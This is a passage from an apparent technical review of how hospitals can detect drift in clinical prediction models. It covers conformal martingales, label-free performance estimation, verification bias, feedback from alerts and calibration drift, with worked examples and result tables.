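A standard conformal martingale reacts to any lasting change in the scores, even one that makes the predictions more accurate. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, developed a version that adapts to mild covariate shift. It runs two martingales:

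1. The first examines only the inputs. When its stake passes a threshold, WATCH starts to reweight the earlier patients, as in weighted conformal prediction.
2. The second examines the prediction errors, compared with the reweighted errors of earlier patients. It raises the alarm if the new errors still look unusual.

WATCH attributes the problem to concept drift if only the second martingale reacts, and to a covariate shift too large for reweighting to correct if both react. This rule can mislead a hospital when the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together, as may have happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

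Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on US survey data about medical spending. After 500 patients, they introduced a mild covariate shift that left the prediction intervals' coverage above its 90% target. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and narrowed the intervals.

They also simulated concept drift in three data sets, only one of them medical, and compared WATCH with a method that tracks the intervals' misses directly. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. "Ever" means each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and "average" means false alarms were at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

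| Data | WATCH, ever | Direct tracking, ever | WATCH, average | Direct tracking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but its advantage was much smaller under the looser one. On these data, the standard martingale detected concept drift about as quickly as WATCH, so the benefit of the weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. All the methods received the true outcome straight after each prediction, which rarely happens in a hospital.

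The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. Early versions of the WATCH paper omitted a necessary condition from the general theory, although the correction did not affect the experiments. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that related tests, run on real forecasts that violated the tests' assumptions, raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Hospital data could cause similar problems if one patient contributes several X-rays or weekend patients differ from weekday ones. A hospital should therefore first run the test on old data from a stable period and count the alarms.

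### Many models, groups and hospitals

A hospital that monitors five models in 20 patient groups has 100 charts. If each chart averages 1,000 weeks between false alarms, the hospital will get a false alarm about every ten weeks. The group charts are still useful, because an overall chart can signal when only the patient mix has changed. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a simulation that added more women from two groups in which a model had low sensitivity, one of which was women aged 80 and over. Overall sensitivity fell and a CUSUM chart detected the change, although the model was the same.

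The usual corrections for multiple testing do not directly apply to continuous monitoring. Any chart with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a hospital that acts on the first alarm has a false discovery rate of 100%, however long it waited. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore limit the error relative to the expected length of monitoring. A hospital that accepts a 5% false discovery rate over 400 days would use α = 0.05/400.

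Their method gives each of K charts a value that measures the evidence for a change, and sorts these values from largest to smallest. It flags the top r charts, for the largest r at which the rth value is at least

K / (αr)

With 100 charts and this α, a single chart has to reach 800,000, but ten charts that change together need to reach only 80,000 each. The charts can cover overlapping groups, such as women and older patients, provided that each chart remains valid when the hospital can see all the others.

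In simulations with 100 charts and 400 time steps, Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared this joint rule with separate charts and with a Bonferroni correction. The delay in the table is the average number of time steps a method took to flag 80% of the charts that had changed.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 charts changed | Delay, 50 charts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
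| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Joint rule | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

The joint rule avoided nearly all the false alarms but took 9 to 24 time steps longer. If a hospital group only needs to know that something has changed somewhere, it can combine the evidence from all its charts and usually raise an alarm sooner. This works well for detecting a software update that slightly affects every site, but staff then have to find out which models and patients it affected.

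*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that comparisons between hospitals must account for patient numbers as well as patient mix. A control limit that gives one false alarm per 1,300 patients gives one every 26 weeks at a hospital with 50 patients a week, but one every 18 days at a hospital with 500. If each hospital instead sets its limit to allow one false alarm a year, the smaller one gets a lower limit and needs fewer patients to detect a change, but detection still takes longer because its patients arrive more slowly.

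## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift without outcomes

A two-sample test or control chart can show that a hospital's data have changed, but not whether the change makes the model worse. In the Ontario X-ray study, the detector raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived, although the model's average AUROC barely changed. Drift is harmful if it worsens a specified performance measure, such as sensitivity, by more than a tolerance set in advance, and checking this directly requires outcome data.

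When outcomes are unavailable, it helps to ask separately whether a test can detect the change, whether the change affects anything the model uses, and whether it worsens the chosen measure.

### A change that provably does no harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated these questions with an exact control. They used two public networks that look for abnormal findings on chest X-rays. Each network summarises an image as a representation h of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer converts these into scores:

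scores = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed weights. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so no score changes. For example, if a score is h₁ + 2h₂, raising h₁ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves it the same. The networks have only 18 outputs, so most possible changes to the 1,024 numbers contain a large part that the last layer ignores.

The researchers applied three sizes of such a change to each network's representations of 2,000 X-rays. The outputs changed by at most 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. They then ran two monitors, both based on maximum mean discrepancy. The first used the representation, condensed to 64 numbers, and flagged all six changes. The second used the scores for five findings and flagged none. The first monitor correctly detected that the representation had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

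Monitoring the representation can miss shifts that monitoring the outputs detects. In a follow-up with two other networks, the researchers changed the representation so that every score rose by the same amount. The output monitor detected the four largest of six shifts, and the representation monitor detected none. A representation monitor also can't detect changes outside the 64 numbers it keeps.

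### Which signals predicted which harm

The main experiment altered the X-rays themselves, applying ten kinds of change, such as brightness, blur and rotation, at three strengths each, for a total of 30 conditions. Across both networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm for 97% of these conditions and the output monitor for 52%. With unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests. At the median condition, about 87% of the change in the representation had no effect on the five scores, which helps explain how a monitor can detect so many changes that hardly matter.

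Badea and colleagues then tested whether the size of a signal predicted the size of the harm. They fitted the relation on nine kinds of change in one network and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other network. The table shows the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm, so a signal is useful only if its value is below 1. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV at a fixed threshold.

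| Signal | Loss in Brier score | Loss in AUROC | Loss in F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Shift in average score | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Discrepancy in probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in average representation | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Discrepancy in representation | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The best signal for the Brier score was the worst for the other two measures, so a hospital has to choose its measure of harm before it chooses a monitor. The evidence is strongest for the Brier score, where the first three signals beat both of the study's simple baselines after correction for multiple testing. The results for the other two measures come from a later analysis without significance tests.

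Both networks missed the study's planned minimum average AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. The plan had no rule for this case, so the researchers kept both networks, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. The shortfall does not affect the exact control, which is algebraic, but better networks might give a different ranking of signals.

The two networks in the follow-up scored 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again flagged all six harmless changes, the output monitor again flagged none, and the average probability was again the best predictor of Brier loss. This time the representation signals also beat the average guess. All the image changes were artificial, and "harm" meant a worse score rather than injury to a patient.

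### Averaging calibrated probabilities

Another approach estimates the performance measure itself. If a model is calibrated, its probabilities already give the expected number of errors. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, use this to fill in the whole confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong alerts and silences. With pᵢ as the predicted risk of patient i,

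true alerts = Σ pᵢ and false alerts = Σ (1 − pᵢ), over patients with an alert

missed cases = Σ pᵢ and correct silences = Σ (1 − pᵢ), over patients without one

Suppose the deterioration score raises alerts for 170 of every 1,000 patients, with an average predicted risk of 47%, and the other 830 patients have an average predicted risk of 2.4%. Before anyone knows who deteriorated, we can estimate that there are about 80 true alerts and 20 missed cases, for an estimated sensitivity of 80% and PPV of 47%.

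Kivimäki and colleagues prove that, if the model is perfectly calibrated for the new patients, the average predicted risk among alerts is an unbiased estimate of the PPV. They also derive the distribution of each measure. If all 170 alerts had a predicted risk of 47%, the number of true alerts would have a standard deviation of 6.5, so the PPV for those patients would probably lie between 39% and 55%. This range accounts for chance but not for poor calibration.

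Calibration can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcome is stable. Suppose a predicted risk of 20% means a true risk of 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. With equal numbers of each, the prediction is right on average, but if 80% of the new patients are older, the true average is 26%. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, therefore recalibrate the model on old patients weighted to resemble the new ones, then average as before. Kivimäki (2025) reports in a talk, *Confidence-based monitoring*, that this method beat earlier ones across more than 900 combinations of data set and model. The data came from the US census, so the result may not carry over to hospital records.

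### Thresholded confidence

Neural networks are often overconfident, so their raw probabilities make poor estimates. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, need only a cut-off. Let s be the probability the model gives to its own answer. On old patients with known outcomes, they choose t so that

share of patients with s > t = accuracy

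The estimated accuracy for new patients is the share with s above the same t. If the score was right for 89% of old patients and 84% of new ones have s above t, the estimate is 84%. A simpler method, the difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare outcome. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended both methods to the confusion matrix by treating positive and negative predictions separately. One cut-off is set so that the share of alerts above it equals the old PPV. The other is set so that the share of non-alerts above it equals the old negative predictive value, the share of non-alerts that are correct. If 90 of 200 alerts exceed the first cut-off next month and 776 of 800 non-alerts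 exceed the second, the estimates are 90 true alerts and 24 missed cases, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 90/114, or 79%.

They tested these methods on three large chest X-ray collections and three diagnoses, training networks on each collection and applying them to the others. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Method | Sensitivity, same collection | Sensitivity, other collections | PPV, same collection | PPV, other collections |
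|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 12.7 | 12.4 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| One cut-off | 2.5 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| Separate cut-offs | 4.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| One confidence difference | 2.4 | 14.6 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Separate confidence differences | 2.4 | 18.8 | 0.8 | 15.5 |

Separate cut-offs did best on the other collections for six of the seven measures tested, but the methods were accurate mainly where nothing had changed. The average error in sensitivity was 10.5 points, more than twice the 5-point loss the imaginary hospital would tolerate, although Flühmann and colleagues call their estimates reliable.

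The researchers traced the errors by changing the data in controlled ways. When they added white bars to the X-rays as a false clue to disease and then made the clue misleading, estimated performance fell, but not as far as true performance. When they varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%, every method had serious errors on some measures. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that misplaced confidence arises partly because a network's probabilities mostly reflect overlap between diagnoses. These probabilities are a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty about images unlike any in the training data.

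Better calibration may make performance estimates more accurate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. Across 6,572 test settings, mostly changes in image acquisition, they report estimation errors 43% lower in real-world classification and over 50% lower in segmentation. However, Flühmann and colleagues found that class-specific calibration improved their X-ray networks' probabilities but did not consistently improve the performance estimates.

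### Why these estimates fail under concept drift

All these estimates depend only on the inputs and the model's outputs, which pure concept drift leaves unchanged. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk, the true PPV falls to 24%, but the estimate stays at 47%.

Drift is more dangerous when a new complication doubles deteriorations among patients without an alert, from 20 to 40 per 1,000, but leaves their recorded data unchanged. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, while the estimated sensitivity stays at 80%. More data or a better network would not correct this estimate.

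Garg and colleagues prove that this limit is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on new patients without an assumption that fixes P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. An assumption that is right for one type of shift gives a wrong estimate of accuracy under another.

For example, suppose the share of patients with an alert rises from 17% to 24%, and, for simplicity, that the alert is the only input. If the cause is a prevalence shift, as in the bad flu season, the PPV (the share of patients with an alert who deteriorate) rises from 47% to 67%. If the cause is a covariate shift, the PPV stays at 47%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so averaging the old probabilities gives 47% either way, which is right only for the covariate shift.

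### D3M

Underspecification can serve as a warning signal. If models that fit the training data equally well also agree about new patients, the training data probably settle those cases. If they start to disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the deployed model may be among them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea:

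1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible scores for each patient. The prediction from the average is the one the hospital uses.
2. Draw m patients from held-out data. Sample K alternative sets of predictions for them, and for each set calculate the share of patients whose prediction differs from the one in use. Record the largest share, φ.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn how large φ normally is.
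4. After deployment, calculate φ for m new patients. Raise an alarm if it is in the top α of the normal values.

With 50 patients per batch, the largest disagreement might exceed 7 patients in only 5% of normal batches. A new batch where it reached 11 would then trigger an alarm. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data, and the network is never retrained during monitoring.

The guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method that searches all models whose error on the training population is low enough. If the new patients cause no extra disagreement among these models, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. That term is small for simple models, but for a large neural network it may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

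D3M needs more new patients to detect harmful drift when the deployed model is less accurate. If ε is the model's error rate and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(ξ − 2ε)². With ξ at 30 percentage points, raising ε from 5% to 10% quadruples the number. If the good models already disagree as much about old patients as about new ones, D3M detects harmful drift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, regardless of sample size.

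Nguyen and colleagues link disagreement to actual errors by assuming that there is no concept drift and that the shift is limited. Their proof of this link has a gap, because it requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the difference between the old and new populations. If the probability of any event differs by at most κ between the populations, the probability that two given models disagree also differs by at most κ. With κ at 20 percentage points, disagreement can rise by at most 20 points, but the proof requires a rise of more than 40. The theory therefore supports D3M as a detector of disagreement, but the evidence linking that disagreement to harm is experimental.

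In the main hospital experiment, a model predicted death within 14 days among general internal medicine patients. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and run on successive six-month periods after that. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than other methods. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and older patients were then added. Performance fell clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected this, so D3M's advantage was in raising fewer alarms when the model still worked.

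Small batches gave less stable results. On heart disease data from different hospitals, D3M detected the deterioration in 69% of tests with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. A classifier trained to separate old data from new detected it in 98%. On microscope images of lymph nodes, the figures were 99% for D3M and 59% for the classifier. D3M also needs careful tuning because one of its settings can make it raise an alarm for everything.

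### Learned error estimators

A hospital can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This may be easier than predicting the outcome, because the second model only has to identify the kinds of patient for whom the first is often wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with a statistical test that remains valid however often the hospital checks the results.

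Their method uses patients with known outcomes to set two cut-offs, without assuming that the predicted size of an error is accurate. One cut-off defines a high error, and the other determines when the estimator flags a patient. Among pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of the flags are false, the method picks the pair that catches the largest share of high errors. It then tracks the share of new patients flagged.

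Suppose the estimator flagged 10% of old patients, 8% correctly and 2% falsely, and now flags 16% of new patients. If false flags are no more common than before, at least 14% of new patients are flagged correctly, a rise of at least 6 points. If the allowances for chance add up to 3 points, the rise is still at least 3 points, which triggers an alarm at a hospital with a tolerance of 2 points.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, provided that false flags do not become more common. This condition would fail if a ward admitted many patients who look hard to predict but are easy. The guarantee does not cover missed drift. If a new complication causes errors in patients the estimator rates as safe, the share flagged does not change.

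In thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, one of them medical, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The estimators explained only 10 to 26% of the variation in errors, so the method does not need an accurate one. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false, so an alarm is more informative than the absence of one.

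Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on their X-rays. It predicted Brier loss no better than guessing the average, though it did better for AUROC. They do not count this result against the original method, because their estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors and they left out the sequential test.

The assumption about false flags isn't needed when outcomes are available. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which Amoukou and colleagues built on, applies the same kind of test to the model's actual errors. This test needs no assumption about the type of shift, but it can detect harmful shifts only as fast as outcomes arrive.

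### Checking the assumptions

Clinicians can check some assumptions that cannot be tested from the data alone. They know whether the ward has a new treatment, a new admission policy or a different definition of the outcome, any of which may change P(y|x). A laboratory can run the same blood samples on the old and new analysers to see whether the results differ. Local infection figures can show whether a rise in alerts coincides with a flu season, which would suggest a prevalence shift. These checks cannot rule out a cause that nobody has noticed.

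A small labelled sample can distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. If the new treatment has halved every risk, a review of 50 randomly chosen alerts would find that about 12 patients deteriorated rather than the expected 24, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Detecting a rise in missed cases takes a larger sample, because they are rare among patients without an alert. If they double from 2.4% to 4.8%, a sample of 50 such patients would contain about two missed cases instead of one, while a sample of 500 would contain about 24 instead of 12.

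The hospital can get more from the same sample by combining it with the predictions for everyone else, a technique called prediction-powered inference. To estimate the event rate, it averages the predicted risks of all N patients and corrects the result using the n patients with known outcomes:

estimate = (1/N) Σ pᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)

If the average predicted risk is 10%, but 200 randomly chosen patients had 10 events where the model predicted 20, the correction subtracts 5 percentage points, giving an estimated event rate of 5%. The better the model predicts, the more precise this estimate is compared with one based on the 200 outcomes alone. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this method to sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC. It also covers samples in which some patients were more likely than others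 to be labeled, if the hospital knows or can estimate those probabilities.

Outcome labels already in the records are a poor substitute for labels from a planned sample. In the intensive care data used by *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), the outcome was a blood result above a threshold, so it was known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the test. Tested patients differed from untested ones, and the patient mix differed between hospitals. Correcting for only one of these differences could misrepresent the model's performance. A hospital checking whether its model still works should review a random sample of patients, including some nobody was worried about.

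## Outcomes that arrive late or are altered by the model's own alerts

Even thousands of outcome labels may not show whether a model still works. Labels often arrive late, doctors collect them mainly for patients they were already worried about, and the care that follows an alert can change the outcome that the label records.

### Late and missing outcomes

Some outcomes, such as death within six months, take a long time to observe. Others are delayed because someone has to label them by hand, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out.

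Delay can also distort the most recent figures. If a model predicts death within 30 days, a death is known on the day it happens, but survival is known only on day 30. Suppose 100 patients received predictions ten days ago and six have died. Those six are the only patients with a known outcome, so a program that used each outcome as it arrived would calculate a death rate of 100%. The hospital has to wait until 30 days after the predictions to calculate the group's death rate.

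An earlier outcome can sometimes substitute for a later one. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal to use deaths within five days to monitor a model of 30-day mortality. This works only while the relation between five-day and 30-day mortality stays the same. If a new treatment postponed deaths from the first week to the third, five-day mortality would fall while 30-day mortality stayed the same.

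Some outcomes never appear in a hospital's records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, warns that its readmission figures may leave out patients who returned to a different hospital.

### Selective verification

Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients who seem likely to have the disease. If a model's alert prompts the test, flagged patients get a confirmed diagnosis far more often than the rest. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem, known as verification bias, in 1983.

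Suppose an AI tool flags 170 of 1,000 patients, of whom 80 have the disease, and misses 20 cases among the other 830. Every flagged patient gets the definitive test, but only 83 of the others do, chosen at random. On average, those 83 include two of the missed cases. Among tested patients, the tool therefore seems to catch 80 of 82 cases, a sensitivity of 98%, and to correctly leave unflagged 81 of the 171 patients without the disease, a specificity of 47%.

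Inverse-probability weighting corrects both figures. Each tested patient counts 1/π times, where π is the probability that a patient like them gets the test. Flagged patients count once and the others ten times:

| | Flagged | Not flagged, tested | Not flagged, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| No disease | 90 | 81 | 810 |

The corrected sensitivity is 80/100 and the corrected specificity 810/900, which are the true values of 80% and 90%.

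The weights must reflect everything that affects both the choice of patients to test and their chance of disease. Suppose that 130 of the 830 unflagged patients have symptoms, including ten of the 20 missed cases. Doctors test half of the patients with symptoms and find five cases, and they test a tenth of the others and find one. Giving all 135 tested patients the same weight would lead to an estimate of 37 missed cases and a sensitivity of 68%. Weighting the two groups separately gives 5 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 20 missed cases, which is correct. If doctors acted on an impression they never recorded, no weighting could fix the estimate.

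A planned random review of unflagged patients avoids this problem because the hospital knows each patient's probability of being selected. But 83 reviews are too few here to estimate sensitivity precisely. About 12% of such samples would contain no missed cases, giving an estimated sensitivity of 100%, while a sample with five missed cases would give an estimate of 62%. The hospital can improve precision by reviewing more patients just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are most common, and giving those patients smaller weights in the estimate.

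The same problem arises when one language model judges another's output before clinicians see it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review samples of both rejected and accepted outputs, because the judge's scoring rules may overlook a kind of harm.

### When alerts prevent the predicted event

Suppose 40 of every 100 patients flagged by a deterioration score would deteriorate under usual care, but alerts lead to extra care that prevents half of these events. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so the measured PPV falls from 40% to 20%. The model has not changed, and it predicts outcomes under usual care as well as before.

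A PPV of 20% could also mean that the alerts prevent nothing and the model has become worse. A hospital that confused these two explanations might switch off a system that was saving patients or keep a useless one.

In the Vanderbilt study, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall in the last year, which could mean either that care had improved or that the model's calibration had worsened. A change in another Vanderbilt model, which predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts, had a clearer explanation. In February 2021, the median number of flagged patients per true case jumped from 19 to 136 because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, the number was only 22.

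Retraining a model on outcomes that its own alerts improved can make it dangerous. In the new records, patients like the 100 flagged ones have a 20% risk, but that is their risk with the extra care. If the alert threshold is 30%, the retrained model will no longer flag these patients. They will then lose the extra care, and the number who deteriorate will return to 40 in 100.

One model can also alter the data another learns from. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give more fluids, it changes the records used to train a kidney-injury model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation with intensive care data in which models predicting kidney injury and death impaired their own performance and each other's.

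Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. For example, a model might flag 100 patients as likely to die even with intensive care. With that care 40 would die, but doctors trust the model and withhold the care, so 60 die. The measured PPV is then 60%, instead of the 40% it would have been with intensive care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a model for decisions can harm patients even if it still ranks them well after deployment.

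### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert for a small random sample of flagged patients and count how many deteriorate. If the hospital flags 2,000 patients a year and withholds the alert for 200 of them (10%), about 80 of the 200 will deteriorate. This gives a PPV of 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Comparing this with the 20% of other flagged patients who deteriorate also shows how much the alerts help. The method assumes that staff treat the 200 as they would if the system did not exist, which may be untrue if earlier alerts have taught nurses whom to watch.

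However, alerts would have prevented about 40 of those 80 deteriorations. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change outcomes, says that holding patients out in this way raises significant ethical questions, especially in medicine. Withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help, for example during a gradual launch when some wards have to wait anyway. It is much harder to justify once a trial has shown a large benefit.

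A silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its predictions, provides unaltered outcomes before launch but cannot detect later drift. For systems in use, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where feasible and quasi-experiments elsewhere. For example, if the alert threshold is a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike, but only those at 21% trigger alerts. Comparing the two groups estimates the effect of an alert without withholding any alerts, but the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

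*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether predictions affect outcomes at all. It suggests repeating the test as part of monitoring, which makes sense because staff may trust a model more or less over time.

### Weighting by the chance of treatment

Doctors give some flagged patients no extra care, and weighting these patients' outcomes can help estimate what would have happened to the rest without it. Suppose half of 100 flagged patients look severely ill, and doctors give extra care to 90% of these but only 50% of the others.

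| Flagged patients | Would deteriorate without extra care | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorate | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who look severely ill | 30 | 5 | 3 | 3/0.1 = 30 |
| 50 others | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5/0.5 = 10 |

Eight of the 30 untreated patients deteriorate, so the unweighted PPV is 27%. The weighted estimate is 40 out of 100, or 40%, which equals the true PPV without extra care.

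The estimate depends heavily on the five severely ill patients whom doctors left untreated. If one more of them deteriorated, the estimate would rise to 50%. If doctors treated every severely ill patient, there would be no untreated ones to weight. This becomes more likely as the model improves and doctors follow it more closely. The method also assumes that the records contain every reason for treatment that is related to the outcome.

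### Monitoring what treatment leaves intact

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) monitor only untreated patients, which avoids estimating the chance of treatment. They check whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the event as often as before. If doctors begin to treat more high-risk patients, the untreated group becomes healthier and the model's AUROC in that group may change, but the event rate at a given predicted risk does not change if either of two assumptions holds.

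The first assumption is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, whether a patient is treated is unrelated to what would happen to them without treatment. If doctors also use other recorded information, such as symptoms, to decide whom to treat, the comparison has to adjust for that too.

The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a 40% risk without treatment, but doctors treat the sicker ones, so only 30% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If 40% of untreated patients later deteriorate and the gap is still 10 points, the risk without treatment for all such patients has risen to 50%.

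Feng and colleagues built a CUSUM chart on this idea and tested it in simulations. In one, doctors over-trusted the model and treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, this greatly delayed detection because few of them remained untreated. When the risk changed among low-risk patients as well, over-trust made little difference to detection time. In another simulation, doctors changed how they chose patients to treat just as the model deteriorated, which broke the second assumption and reduced the chart's power to detect the deterioration by 30%.

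They also applied the chart to the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change in May. The department had changed how it gave these drugs, and the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and their health. The model had played no part in these patients' care, so the test does not show how well the chart handles real feedback.

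Monitoring raised no alarm for a version of the model that was retrained after every ten patients. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because the monitoring began only in October 2020, five months after the apparent change.

Alternatively, the model can predict two risks for each patient, one with extra care and one without. For the 100 flagged patients, the predictions would average 20% with extra care and 40% without. If all 100 received extra care and 20 deteriorated, the result would match the 20% prediction.

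Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model of this kind. It predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days, with or without an early follow-up appointment. They compared three things a hospital could monitor:

- **Overall predictive values:** the PPV and the negative predictive value, corrected by weighting.
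- **Predictive values in chosen groups:** the same measures for each group separately.
- **Overconfidence:** whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group, given the care each patient received. This needs no weights.

Each method was tested with data from ordinary care and from randomised treatment. Monitoring overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, but its alarms are harder to interpret because they can come from a small group of patients for whom the model was never well calibrated.

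A chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected changes fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the model's launch had already lowered the measured PPV, but it was among the slowest in some other simulations. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that group.

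Randomised and ordinary data gave similar results for overconfidence, so the researchers consider ordinary data a reasonable choice for this model. Using ordinary data would avoid the ethical drawbacks of randomisation, but it again requires records of every relevant reason for treatment.

### Why predicted risks drift while the ranking holds

A pure prevalence shift changes every patient's odds by the same factor, so the predicted risks become wrong but the AUROC stays the same. A simple way to describe such calibration drift is to fit

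log odds of true risk = a + b × log odds of predicted risk

In a calibrated model, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If every patient's true odds halve, a becomes −0.69 and b stays at 1. A predicted risk of 20% then corresponds to a true risk of 11%, and a predicted risk of 50% to a true risk of 33%.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reproduced this pattern in simulations with rising or falling event rates. Without updates, the intercept moved further from zero at each prediction time. The slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. The C-index, a ranking measure similar to the AUROC, averaged 0.81 in the final period with or without updates.

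Sharon Davis and colleagues found the same in real records in their nine-year study of kidney-injury models, mentioned at the start. They built the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

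The same paper describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

Calibration can drift when care improves or when hospitals change how they measure a predictor. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples of the second cause.

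### Detecting calibration drift

Hospitals that updated models usually did so on a fixed schedule, which could be inefficient or even harmful, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) explained when it announced an alternative by Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It keeps a calibration curve, which gives the observed event rate at each predicted risk, and adjusts the curve slightly whenever a new outcome arrives.
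2. It records the gap between each predicted risk and the curve.
3. It compares older and newer gaps within a window of recent patients. If the newer gaps are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm.
4. It drops the older patients from the window and offers the rest as data for updating the model.

For example, if the gap averaged 2 percentage points in 3,000 earlier patients and 6 points in the latest 500, the detector might keep only the latest 500. In simulations, these windows consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began. A curve is also more informative than the ratio of observed to expected events, which can be exactly 1 if a model underestimates high risks and overestimates low ones.

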